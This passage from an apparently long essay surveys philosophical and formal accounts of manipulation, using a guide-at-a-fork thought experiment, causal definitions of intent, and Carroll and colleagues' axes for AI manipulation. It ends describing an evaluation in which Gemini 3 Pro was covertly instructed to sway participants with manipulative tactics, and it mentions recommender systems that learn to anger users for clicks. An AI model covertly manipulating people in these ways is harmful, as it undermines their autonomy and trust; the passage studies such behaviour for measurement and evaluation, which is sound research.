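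The test also gives the same result for some acts that aren't coercive. If the guide is felling timber and accidentally drops a second tree across the right road, the traveller loses 2.2 there, the same as from the fine. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the term "coercee-focused" for accounts that explain coercion by how the target's situation changes. Such an account misses the difference between the accident and the fine, because the traveller's situation is the same whether or not anyone meant to steer him.

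Some critics think the test would also miss some coercion, because they believe offers can coerce. A starving man may have no real alternative to a job at a miserable wage, yet the employer who offers it has made none of his options worse. On the usual account this is exploitation at most. Anyone who thinks the employer coerces him needs to measure how bad his other options already were, as well as how much the employer changed them.

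### Manipulation that leaves or widens options

Manipulation is harder for these measures to detect. Joseph Raz's view that manipulation does not change a person's options fits the frightening story, which scores zero in every column of the table. There are exceptions. A friend who threatens to sulk makes one option slightly worse, and many people would call that manipulative. But if Raz is right about even some cases, measuring options is not enough to detect all manipulation.

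In an extreme example from Garnett, A puts a chip in B's brain that changes what B wants. Before A switches it on, B is 99% likely to choose $x$, and afterwards he is 99% likely to choose $y$. B can still choose either, so his empowerment is 1 bit throughout. His effective empowerment stays at 0.08 bits, because he is just as predictable as before. The KL divergence from his old to his new behaviour is 6.5 bits. Both measures of options therefore fail to detect an almost total takeover of his choice.

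Some philosophers nevertheless count this as a loss of options. Kramer argues that someone who controls another person's mind prevents her from choosing otherwise. Garnett replies that wanting one thing doesn't prevent a person from choosing another, since otherwise people would be free to do only what they most wanted. A very honest woman is free to steal even though she is almost certain not to. He adds that preferences don't become obstacles just because someone else caused them. If they did, rational persuasion would prevent people from doing whatever they had been persuaded not to do, because good arguments change preferences too.

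Manipulation can give its target more options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own choices. Suppose he did it by playing on her rivalry with her sister. If she could have entered four careers before the class and can enter eight after it, her empowerment over her career rises from 2 bits to 3. He made none of her options worse, so his manipulation also passes the option-value test.

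Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could say that the teacher briefly reduced the student's autonomy when she enrolled and increased it afterwards. That may well be true, but her options when she enrolled don't show the reduction, because she was free to turn the class down. If another teacher had told her which careers the class led to, she would have had the same choice when she enrolled and the same eight careers open to her at the end. If he had honestly persuaded her to spend ten years training as a surgeon instead, she might have ended up with fewer careers open to her than she had after being manipulated.

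## Tests of whether influence works through the target's reasoning

The two teachers differed only in how they got the student to decide. One played on her rivalry with her sister, and the other told her where the class led. A *rational-agency condition* requires legitimate influence to work through the target's capacity to respond to reasons. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) similarly defines manipulation as influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. It is hard to specify what an influencer has to do to someone's reasoning for the influence to count as manipulation.

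### Bypassing and subverting reason

One view is that manipulators bypass the target's reasoning altogether. The best supporting example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message to drink Coke flashes by too fast to notice and the viewer goes out and buys one. Such advertising probably doesn't work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation.

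Ordinary manipulation is rarely like this. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a candidate, Jones, who is very sceptical about religion but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. This works only if the voters infer that he is like them and conclude that they have a reason to vote for him. Jones seems to manipulate the voters even though he depends on their ability to reason.

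A looser version counts any non-rational influence as a bypass, even if the target thinks the decision over. This covers the frightening story, but it also covers appeals to feeling that few people would call manipulation, such as a father asking his son to imagine being the boy he teased. If someone replies that feelings are part of reason, the account no longer shows which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which was much of what it was supposed to explain.

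Perhaps manipulators subvert reasoning instead of bypassing it. Officials who want more power might frighten the public through a compliant press and then present their bill as a security measure, so that people give safety too much weight. A manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness in someone's reasoning. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor thinks it would be futile to treat a very ill woman of ninety for a curable ailment, but she insists. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides against it. The doctor left her ability to reason intact, but he kept it from serving its purpose, which was to get her the treatment she valued.

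Gorin then gives two cases in which the targets reason well. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can check, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also correct.

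Both the would-be liar and Green influence people only by giving them good reasons, and Gorin concludes that good reasons can be used to manipulate people. Green's case is more convincing, because someone could object that the would-be liar only prepared to manipulate his target and never did so.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

Other accounts focus on what the influencer is trying to produce in the target. Claudia Mills, whom Gorin quotes, says a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and cares only whether they work. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better, as Green does.

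In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) spells out the ideals in the broader account that Barnhill started from. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes her and tries to make Peter angry, though only regret is appropriate. Noggle counts this as manipulation even if Paul tells no lies.

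The account also fits the frightening story, which draws the traveller's attention to a drowning that has no bearing on his choice. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well, since they need not fool anyone. Noggle's answer for sulking is that it is meant to make someone give the sulker's preference too much weight, as when Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn to choose where they eat. But Gretel may know exactly how much his preference should count and give in because she wants a pleasant evening.

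Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat some manipulation as pressure. In their example, which the encyclopedia entry quotes, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it but agrees because refusing would be awkward. She could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, so the doctor hasn't coerced her. This suggests a scale of pressure with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation between them.

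Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. Iago uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to persuade Othello that his wife is unfaithful, without pressuring him to believe it. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

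Noggle's more recent *Mistake Account*, from his 2025 book, explains both trickery and pressure as ways of causing a mistake. Trickery gets someone to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets someone to act against her better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. The account fits the patient well if she thinks she should refuse the drug but gives in to end an awkward minute. But she might sensibly decide that her doctor's goodwill is worth more to her than avoiding a mild drug. The doctor has put her under the same pressure, but it is hard to identify a mistake on the patient's part. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works through akrasia.

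Cohen rejects the search for a single definition of manipulation. He thinks the word expresses a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. How well the metaphor fits depends on several features, such as whether the influencer exploits a weakness or hides what he is doing, and no set of these features is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation.

### Failing to track reasons

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the encyclopedia entry quotes. This explains what is wrong with Green's campaign. She would have argued for the popular policies whether they were good or bad, so their merits did not affect what she told voters.

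On Massimo Renzo's account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator still relies on her ability to reason. Iago's plan, for example, works only if Othello draws conclusions from the handkerchief.

The accounts seem to differ about some cases. Green's voters had good reasons and acted on them, so it isn't clear that she interfered with anything, though Renzo might reply that she kept them from giving enough weight to her environmental plans. In the reverse case, the kindly guide responds to an excellent reason when he uses the frightening story to get the traveller safely across, but the traveller does not. A measure based on reasoning therefore needs to examine how both the target and the influencer respond to reasons.

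### Whether the evidence and payoffs warranted the shift

One way to examine the target's response is to compare how he behaves after the influence with how he would behave if he had responded to it reasonably. Let $p$ be his actual probabilities for each action $b$ after the influencer's act $a$. Let $w$ be his *warranted* probabilities. These are what they would be if he changed his beliefs only as far as the evidence justified, valued each option by its expected consequences for him, and otherwise chose in his usual slightly erratic way. The excess shift is

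$$E(a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(b\mid a)\,\big\|\,w(b\mid a)\,\big]$$

The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from the philosophers' own accounts. It gives all four acts at the fork a score of zero. Suppose guides there are right nine times out of ten. The true report then justifies 90% confidence in the left bridge, which warrants a 90% chance of going left. The lie warrants the same chance, because the traveller has equally good reason to believe it. The fine and the cleared tree also warrant a 90% chance, by changing the drawbacks of the roads. In every case, his actual chance of going left equals the warranted 90%.

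The story contains no information about either bridge and changes neither road, so the traveller's warranted chance of going left is still 50%. His actual chance is 90%, so the excess is 0.531 bits, which is the story's entire influence score. The score is the same whichever bridge is standing, so the kindly guide can't reduce it by getting the traveller across the river.

Accuracy gain, the benefit test and the option tests all fail to identify the story as manipulation. The excess shift identifies it but misses both the lie and the threat, because people who believe a credible liar or obey a man with a knife may be reasoning very well. Anyone who counts lying as manipulation, as Noggle does, would also need accuracy gain.

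A positive score doesn't prove manipulation either. Suppose the traveller knows that a guide is right only half the time but still places 90% confidence in what the guide says. The excess is 0.531 bits even if the guide is honest and happens to be right. The mistake is the traveller's, and the guide may not know about it.

The score can also be high when someone responds too little. If the traveller ignores a reliable guide and still splits evenly between the roads, his excess is 0.737 bits, more than the frightened traveller's. An observer can fix this by comparing the gap between actual and warranted behaviour before and after the influence. The stubborn traveller's gap was 0.737 bits both before and after the guide spoke, so the guide didn't widen it. The frightening story widened the other traveller's gap from zero to 0.531 bits.

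It is harder to decide which consequences count. As in the benefit test, the story's score depends on whether dread counts as a harm to the traveller. If the dread is as bad for him as the fine, avoiding the right road is sensible and the excess falls to zero. If it is half as bad, the warranted chance of going left is 75% and the excess is 0.10 bits. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, we can't tell from his behaviour alone which of these is correct.

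### Whether the influence would have worked for a bad option

An observer can test the influencer's side by asking whether the influence would have worked as well if the option it favoured had been bad. This is close to Gorin's idea of tracking reasons. At the fork, the observer compares the traveller's chance of going left when the left bridge stands with his chance when it is down, keeping the guide's aims and habits the same. In the table, the kindly guide always steers people towards the standing bridge, and the indifferent guide wants them on the left road whatever state the bridges are in.

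| What the guide does | Excess shift (bits) | Chance of left if the left bridge stands | Chance of left if it is down | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest guide reports | 0 | 90% | 10% | +80 |
| Liar reports | 0 | 10% | 90% | −80 |
| Kindly guide tells the story | 0.531 | 90% | 10% | +80 |
| Indifferent guide tells the story | 0.531 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Indifferent guide threatens a fine | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
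| Indifferent guide clears a tree | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The comparison separates the honest guide from the liar, but the kindly guide's story scores as well as the honest report. The observer could try to prevent this by also keeping the guide's words fixed. The story about the right road would then frighten the traveller just as much if the left bridge were down, so it would score zero. But a trusting traveller would also believe the words "the left bridge stands" if they were false, so the honest report would score zero too. Most of what people learn from each other would fail this test, because listeners can seldom check what a speaker tells them.

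The two tests make up for some of each other's failures. The excess shift identifies the kindly guide's story, in which the traveller responds badly to a guide with good motives. The bad-option comparison identifies Green, whose voters respond properly but who doesn't care whether her arguments are good. She would have promoted the popular policies just as skilfully if they had been harmful.

Gorin's would-be liar is a harder case. He wouldn't have given bad advice, because it would have cost him your trust, so each piece of his advice passes the test. But he was also getting you to trust him, and that would have worked equally well if he had stayed in the country and trusting him had been a bad idea. The result depends on whether the observer treats the advice or the trust as what he was recommending.

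The cleared tree example shows that "bad" needs specifying too. Clearing the tree draws the traveller to the left road even when the bridge is down, but not because the guide has tricked him. A clear road is easier to walk whatever the state of the bridge. The observer can instead ask whether clearing the tree would have worked if the road had been no easier. It would not have, so the act passes. A threat does worse on a similar question, since a convincing bluff works just as well as a real fine.

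These choices matter most if someone builds the measure into a machine. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about what should motivate AI systems, expresses a wish for a well-defined notion of manipulation that would hold up against attempts to satisfy its letter while defeating its purpose. The excess shift alone wouldn't hold up, because a program required to keep it at zero could still lie to anyone who had good reason to trust the program.

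### Feelings, nagging and limited reasoning

The excess shift helps explain why graphic health warnings don't seem manipulative. Suppose a smoker thinks, on reflection, that she ought to quit. If she acted on that judgement in her usual erratic way, she would have a 90% chance of trying this year, but her actual chance is 50%. A photograph of a diseased lung raises it to 90%. Her gap from warranted behaviour falls from 0.737 bits to zero, so the photograph has corrected a mistake. An equally vivid photograph of a very rare vaccine injury could widen the gap for a parent who had already weighed the risk correctly.

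The photograph of a diseased lung does worse on the bad-option comparison, because it would probably put people off smoking even if smoking were harmless. But an honest health department would have no reason to print it in that case. As with the guide's report, the result depends largely on whether the observer keeps the message fixed or lets the sender respond to the facts.

Moral appeals to feeling raise the same issue. Noggle imagines someone vividly describing starving children so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this non-rational moral persuasion but doesn't count it as manipulation, because it moves the listener towards the ideal. The excess shift matches his judgement only if the children's suffering counts as a reason for the listener to act. If only her own comfort counts, almost any donation is excessive. The bad-option comparison points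 to a danger in such appeals, because the same description would raise as much money for one of the charities in another of Noggle's cases, which spend most of what they collect on overheads and large salaries.

For guilt trips, an observer has to decide how much guilt is appropriate. Suppose a mother sighs that she supposes she will manage alone for the holiday, and this raises the probability that her son comes home from 50% to 90%. If a fair amount of guilt would have raised it to 60%, the excess is 0.33 bits. But the 60% is a moral judgement, and the son and his mother may disagree about it. Her sigh also does badly on the other comparison if she would have sighed just as sadly when the trip was likely to make him lose his job.

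Nagging scores differently depending on why it works. If a father buys his daughter a phone because he has decided that peace is worth the money, he has responded correctly to something that really is unpleasant, and the excess is zero. If he still thinks he shouldn't buy it, even allowing for the noise, his warranted chance of buying might be 10%. If the nagging makes his actual chance 90%, the excess is 2.54 bits. Only this second case fits Noggle's Mistake Account. Michael Cholbi, whom the encyclopedia entry cites, suggests that it might happen because someone whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect his considered values. The daughter's nagging probably fails the bad-option comparison in both cases, because she would nag as hard for a phone that was bad for her.

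In courtship, there seems to be no warranted amount of influence. According to the encyclopedia entry, Sarah Buss argues that people often encourage love by means that deserve to be called manipulation, and that an autonomous person wouldn't want to eliminate all of them. A man who falls for a woman over one charming dinner has clearly gone beyond the evidence, but it would be strange to measure the excess in bits, and stranger to think that she owed him a more balanced presentation.

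The idea of a warranted response is hard to apply to targets with limited reasoning. Gorin describes a doctor who words the risks of a treatment so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice she would endorse when well. The wording makes up for her impaired reasoning and brings her closer to her own considered judgement, so the excess shift falls. Gorin still thinks the doctor manipulates her, but he sees nothing wrong with it, because she can't respond well to reasons and the choice is a good one from her own point of view. On his view, then, a falling excess can indicate that manipulation is harmless, but not that it didn't happen.

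The depressed patient's earlier judgement can serve as a standard, but a two-year-old who won't put her coat on has never made a judgement that could. An observer could instead use the choice an ideally sensible adult would make for her. But by that standard, almost anything her parents do to get the coat on her would bring her closer to what is warranted.

### Which reasons count

The encyclopedia entry raises this as a general challenge to accounts based on reasons. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among other kinds, and until a theory specifies which kind it uses, nobody can tell which acts it covers. The choice makes a large difference in the fork example. The excess shifts above compare the traveller with someone who responded correctly to the traveller's evidence. The table adds a comparison with someone who knew which bridge was standing and so would take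 the right road 94% of the time.

| What the guide does | Excess given the traveller's evidence (bits) | Excess given the facts (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | 0 | 0.02 |
| Lies | 0 | 3.19 |
| Tells the story when the left bridge stands | 0.531 | 0.02 |
| Tells the story when the left bridge is down | 0.531 | 3.19 |

If the standard is the facts, the test detects the lie but no longer detects the kindly guide's story. It also becomes more like a test of whether the traveller ends up on the right road, which accuracy gain and the benefit test already covered. If the standard is the traveller's evidence, the test detects the story but misses the lie.

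Moral and self-interested reasons can also lead to opposite results. In Barnhill's example, an embezzler gives the money back because her father makes her feel guilty. His influence goes far beyond what was warranted if only her own interests count as reasons, but if moral reasons count, he has led her to do what she should have done.

A person's own values may also be the wrong standard. Gorin imagines a man, Jacques, who believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and after reflecting on them Jacques takes his own life. His reasoning was consistent with his beliefs, so an excess shift based on his own values might be zero. Most people would say that he had no good reason to die and that James exploited a terrible mistake. To get that answer from the test, an observer has to replace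 Jacques's view of what makes life worth living with a better one, and a paternalist could claim the same authority over anyone whose values he disliked.

Noggle considers three possible standards: what is really ideal for the target, what the target thinks is ideal, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target. He doubts that anyone can work out the objective standard, and he chooses the influencer's. This makes manipulating like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true. It also means that people can always know whether they are manipulating someone, which matters if the point is to tell them not to. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept of manipulation.

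On Noggle's view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and adds that the sincere racist may well be worse than one who is only pretending. Likewise, a child who sulks because he sincerely believes his wishes matter most isn't manipulating his parents. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would count the racist as a manipulator, and Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point.

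Gorin objects that Noggle's standard misses manipulators who want their targets to do what is best, such as the kindly guide. Radim Belohrad defends Noggle against Gorin in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, and also argues there that manipulators always deceive people about their intentions. Noggle could say that the kindly guide intends a fault, since he wants the traveller to feel a fear that he knows is irrelevant, even though he hopes it will lead the traveller to the right road.

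Noggle's standard would make the warranted response depend on the influencer's beliefs. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle thinks that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones, we would have to know how much anger Smith considered reasonable, how angry he thought Jones already was, and how he expected his words to affect Jones.

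## The influencer's intent and concealment

Noggle looks to the influencer's beliefs because some differences between acts have no effect on the target. Suppose the right-hand bridge is standing, and two guides each tell the traveller that it is the left-hand one. One guide is lying, and the other believes what he says because he has held his map upside down. The traveller trusts both at 90%, so he usually takes the left road and finds no bridge. Every measure described so far gives the two guides the same scores, even over many days if the mistaken guide always holds his map upside down. An observer has to know something about the guides themselves to tell them apart.

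### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Harm concerns what happens to the target. Its main difficulty, which benefit tests share, is that someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. An incentive gives observers a reason to expect the influence before they see it. Engineers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which links the system's decisions to their effects and to the training reward. If a path runs from a decision through the user's mood to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that mood. A program rewarded for clicks over several months might have this incentive, because a user it angers today may click more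 next week.

But the program may never learn to exploit the incentive. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, since a language model may copy manipulative passages from the text it learned from. Carroll and colleagues add that the diagram can be hard to draw. Engineers have to decide how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system may not represent people in those terms.

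*Intent* is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An observer could test for this by changing the consequences of the system's actions and checking whether it adapts. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires. Many proposed measures also depend on knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which researchers can seldom inspect.

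Leaving intent out also creates a problem. Systems in training often try actions at random to learn their effects. If one of these trials happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded, a definition based on the other three axes would classify it as manipulation, though it looks more like an accident.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because she can't consent to influence she doesn't notice and may fail to resist it. Researchers could ask users what they noticed, but users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether an app changed their habits may prompt them to say yes. A rough substitute is to measure how well users can predict what the system will do. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single answer to what must be hidden for influence to count as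 covert. A user may not know how a program ranks posts, how engineers trained it, or even that a program is involved.

### A causal definition of intent

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if he wouldn't have acted as he did had the act made no difference to that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance and is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if it couldn't hurt Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

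*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. In the paper's simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if some other act would be just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed to follow.

Suppose the liar's cousin runs an inn on the left road, and the liar gains 1 whenever a traveller goes that way. Lying is worth 0.9 to him and silence 0.5. If the traveller were guaranteed to take the same road after silence as after the lie, silence would also be worth 0.9 and the liar would have no reason to lie. He therefore intends the traveller to take the left road.

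The guide also intends the false belief, because silence would be worth 0.9 if the traveller already held it. For the guide, the belief is only a means, but the definition covers means as well as ends. He foresees that the traveller won't cross the bridge, but doesn't intend it. If the traveller missed the bridge as often as he would after the lie, but chose his road as he would after silence, silence would still be worth only 0.5.

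An agent may have several reasons for acting, none of them enough alone. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows an observer to guarantee several outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. This condition excludes outcomes that are not among her reasons, such as the newsletter the charity also sends her.

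Chance is the other complication, because half of all travellers would have gone left without the lie, and the guide can't intentionally cause what would have happened anyway. So the observer guarantees the outcome only in particular cases, again as few as possible. If, as before, a traveller's mood on a given day is the same with or without the guide, the lie changes which road 40% of travellers take, and the guide intentionally causes only those travellers to go left.

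Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy, $U$ the agent's utility, $Y$ a set of outcomes and $w$ the cases in which the observer guarantees them. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\,U\ \text{with}\ Y\ \text{fixed, in the cases}\ w,\ \text{at its values under}\ \pi\,\big]$$

The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if this holds for some alternative and would fail for any smaller $Y$ or $w$. For the guide with the cousin, both sides equal 0.9.

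The definition separates a lie from a mistake by taking the expectations from the agent's own beliefs. The table also includes a spiteful liar, who gains only if the traveller fails to cross. All three guides say that the left bridge is standing, although it is down.

| Guide | Intends a belief he knows to be false | Intends the traveller to go left | Intends him to miss the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
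| Liar with a cousin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spiteful liar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man with the map upside down | No | Yes | No |

All three score the same on every measure taken on the traveller. But the definition doesn't determine which of these aims are manipulative. An honest guide also intends the traveller to believe something and take a particular road. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender program can hold a viewer's attention with shows she likes or with addictive ones. In either case, the program intends her to watch, when its policy is compared with one that holds her attention less often.

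The results also depend on which alternatives the observer compares the lie with. Suppose the liar could also have sent the traveller left by threatening a fine, but collecting fines is a nuisance. He lied to send the traveller left if the alternative was silence, but only to avoid that nuisance if the alternative was the threat. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the observer choose the alternatives and accept that intentions depend on the model.

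Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. The left road leads only to the fallen bridge, so an observer might treat "goes left" and "misses the bridge" as one event. The liar with the cousin would then intend the traveller to miss the bridge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence when someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a man because hitting him will stop it. The person intends to hit the man but not to kill him, unless the model combines the collision and the death into a single event.

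### Reading intent from behaviour

An observer seldom knows an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with the definition if the agent would choose the best policy whenever an outcome is guaranteed in this way, and prefers one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

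If an observer at the fork told each guide that a ferry would carry the traveller across from either road, the man with the map would have no reason to speak. The liar with the cousin would still want the traveller to pass the inn, so he would keep lying.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get an ambulance on its way.

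In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him, which is hard to believe. The extra sentence probably alerted the model to what the text was for. When an experimenter tells a language model that an outcome is already guaranteed, the statement may also give the model other information.

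Ward and colleagues concede that the test may also attribute intent to a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat turns the heating off when sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this standard it intends the room to be warm. They think the test is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

### Hidden influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's claim that "manipulation is hidden influence", by which they mean influence that the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition fits lies, misdirection and the framing of surgical risks. It fits the frightening story less neatly, because the traveller knows that he has heard a story and that he is afraid, although he doesn't know why the guide told it.

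Nagging and peer pressure are harder to reconcile with the view that manipulation must be hidden, since the target will almost certainly notice them. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes Taylor, who finds a cheap place to stay in a fraternity house. He hates drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep his place. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people often complain about manipulative advertisements. If manipulation had to be hidden, people who noticed enough to complain would be misusing the word.

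Defenders could say that the influencer only has to hide his purpose, or only has to try to hide the influence. Neither reply covers a daughter who nags her father for a phone, since she is open about what she wants and how she means to get it. Another reply, which Carroll and colleagues give, is that open pressure is coercion. They say that people who are aware of an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This makes the daughter a coercer, although her father could refuse and put up with the noise.

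Concealment isn't sufficient for manipulation either. Few people know how a spelling checker works, but it doesn't manipulate them by correcting "recieve". Carroll and colleagues point out that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people don't understand them. Jongepier and Klenk suggest focusing on a claim both sides can accept, namely that manipulation is harder to resist when people don't know about it.

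### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk thinks a manipulator is someone who doesn't care how he influences people. Such a person uses whatever method works, whereas a persuader chooses a method because it will reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

On this account, an influencer avoids manipulation only if his method reveals reasons and he would have chosen another method if it had not. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to recognise and act on a reason she has. An appeal to feeling can meet both conditions, and so can a poster that lists the real benefits of a medicine, even if the marketer who put it up does not care about his readers' welfare.

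The kindly guide fails the account's test because his story reveals no reason to avoid the right road. Gorin's candidate Green fails too, since she gave voters good arguments only because they worked. The account also covers people who habitually sulk or use charm to get their way without planning to manipulate anyone.

The man with the map is harder to classify. He spoke because he thought his report would reveal a reason, so he doesn't seem careless in Klenk's sense, even if he was careless in reading the map. But the report was false and revealed no reason to go left. He meets Klenk's standard only if his "method" was honest reporting in general, rather than this particular report.

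Threats are harder to classify. Klenk says that coercers, unlike manipulators, care about reasons, because a threat works by giving the victim a reason. Yet he counts it as manipulation when Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. This threat also works by giving her a reason. Jongepier and Klenk make this point about pressure when they criticise Noggle, and it seems to count against Klenk's account as well.

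The account looks well suited to systems trained to produce an effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues had a chatbot send the reply predicted to be most persuasive, revealing a reason helped a reply get selected only if it made the reply more persuasive, as predicted. An observer can learn this from the training method without asking about the chatbot's intentions. Klenk also suggests using causal models to check whether an influencer chooses a method that doesn't reveal reasons over methods that do.

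But such a chatbot would count as manipulative even when, like Green, it sent a sound argument. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing, so on this account a chatbot that happens to use good evidence is as manipulative as one that invents evidence. It is also unclear how to classify a chatbot whose training weights persuasion nine times as heavily as accuracy.

It is also unclear whether a program can be careless. We don't call a flood careless, because it can't take care. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether a manipulator must be capable of following norms of care. If it must, the carelessness might belong to the engineers who chose what to reward, at least where they could have foreseen the result.

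### Whether manipulation requires intent

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that people often conflate: a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them, and he must have an intention with some particular content. In Noggle's account, for example, the manipulator intends to make someone fall short of an ideal.

To support the more general requirement, they cite an odd apology imagined by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone is sorry for having manipulated you but says he didn't mean to and didn't realise he was doing it. However, Baron requires only that a manipulator aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne goes further and argues that people can manipulate unwittingly.

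The case against requiring intent for manipulation is strongest for programs. Suppose a recommender learns from clicks that angry posts hold people's attention, and a woman spends her evenings reading the ones it shows her. The engineers wanted clicks and didn't know the program was making her angry. If manipulation requires intent and programs can't form intentions, neither the program nor the engineers manipulated her, although she lost her evenings just as she would have if an editor had planned it.

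Carroll and colleagues note that a definition of manipulation centred on the effects on people, rather than their source, would give little weight to incentives. Such a definition could leave out intent for the same reason. An observer could then judge whether the woman was manipulated by asking whether she noticed the influence, whether she responded to it reasonably and whether it harmed her, without settling whether programs have intentions.

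This approach can't distinguish the liar from the man with the map, because they affect the traveller in the same way. The difference may not matter when deciding whether to compensate the traveller, but it matters a good deal when deciding what to do about the guides. Turning the map the right way up will correct one guide's directions, while the liar will probably lie again. The recommender's engineers face a similar choice. If the angry posts came from a random trial, they may not come back. But if the program showed them because anger brings clicks, it may well make her angry some other way after the engineers remove those posts.

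## How current evaluations and law separate kinds of influence

The recommender's engineers would need to know both how much the program changes people's behaviour and how it does so. Recent evaluations of language models measure the two separately, and European law makes them separate conditions for a ban.

### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a language model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in total across the UK, the US and India.

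One account defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. By this definition, manipulation always does *process harm*, even if it fails. It does *outcome harm* only if it changes what someone believes or does and the change is bad for them.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. About a third then read six information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model, which had a covert goal to win them over to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the other, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition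 or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained afterwards.

To measure process harm, a second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
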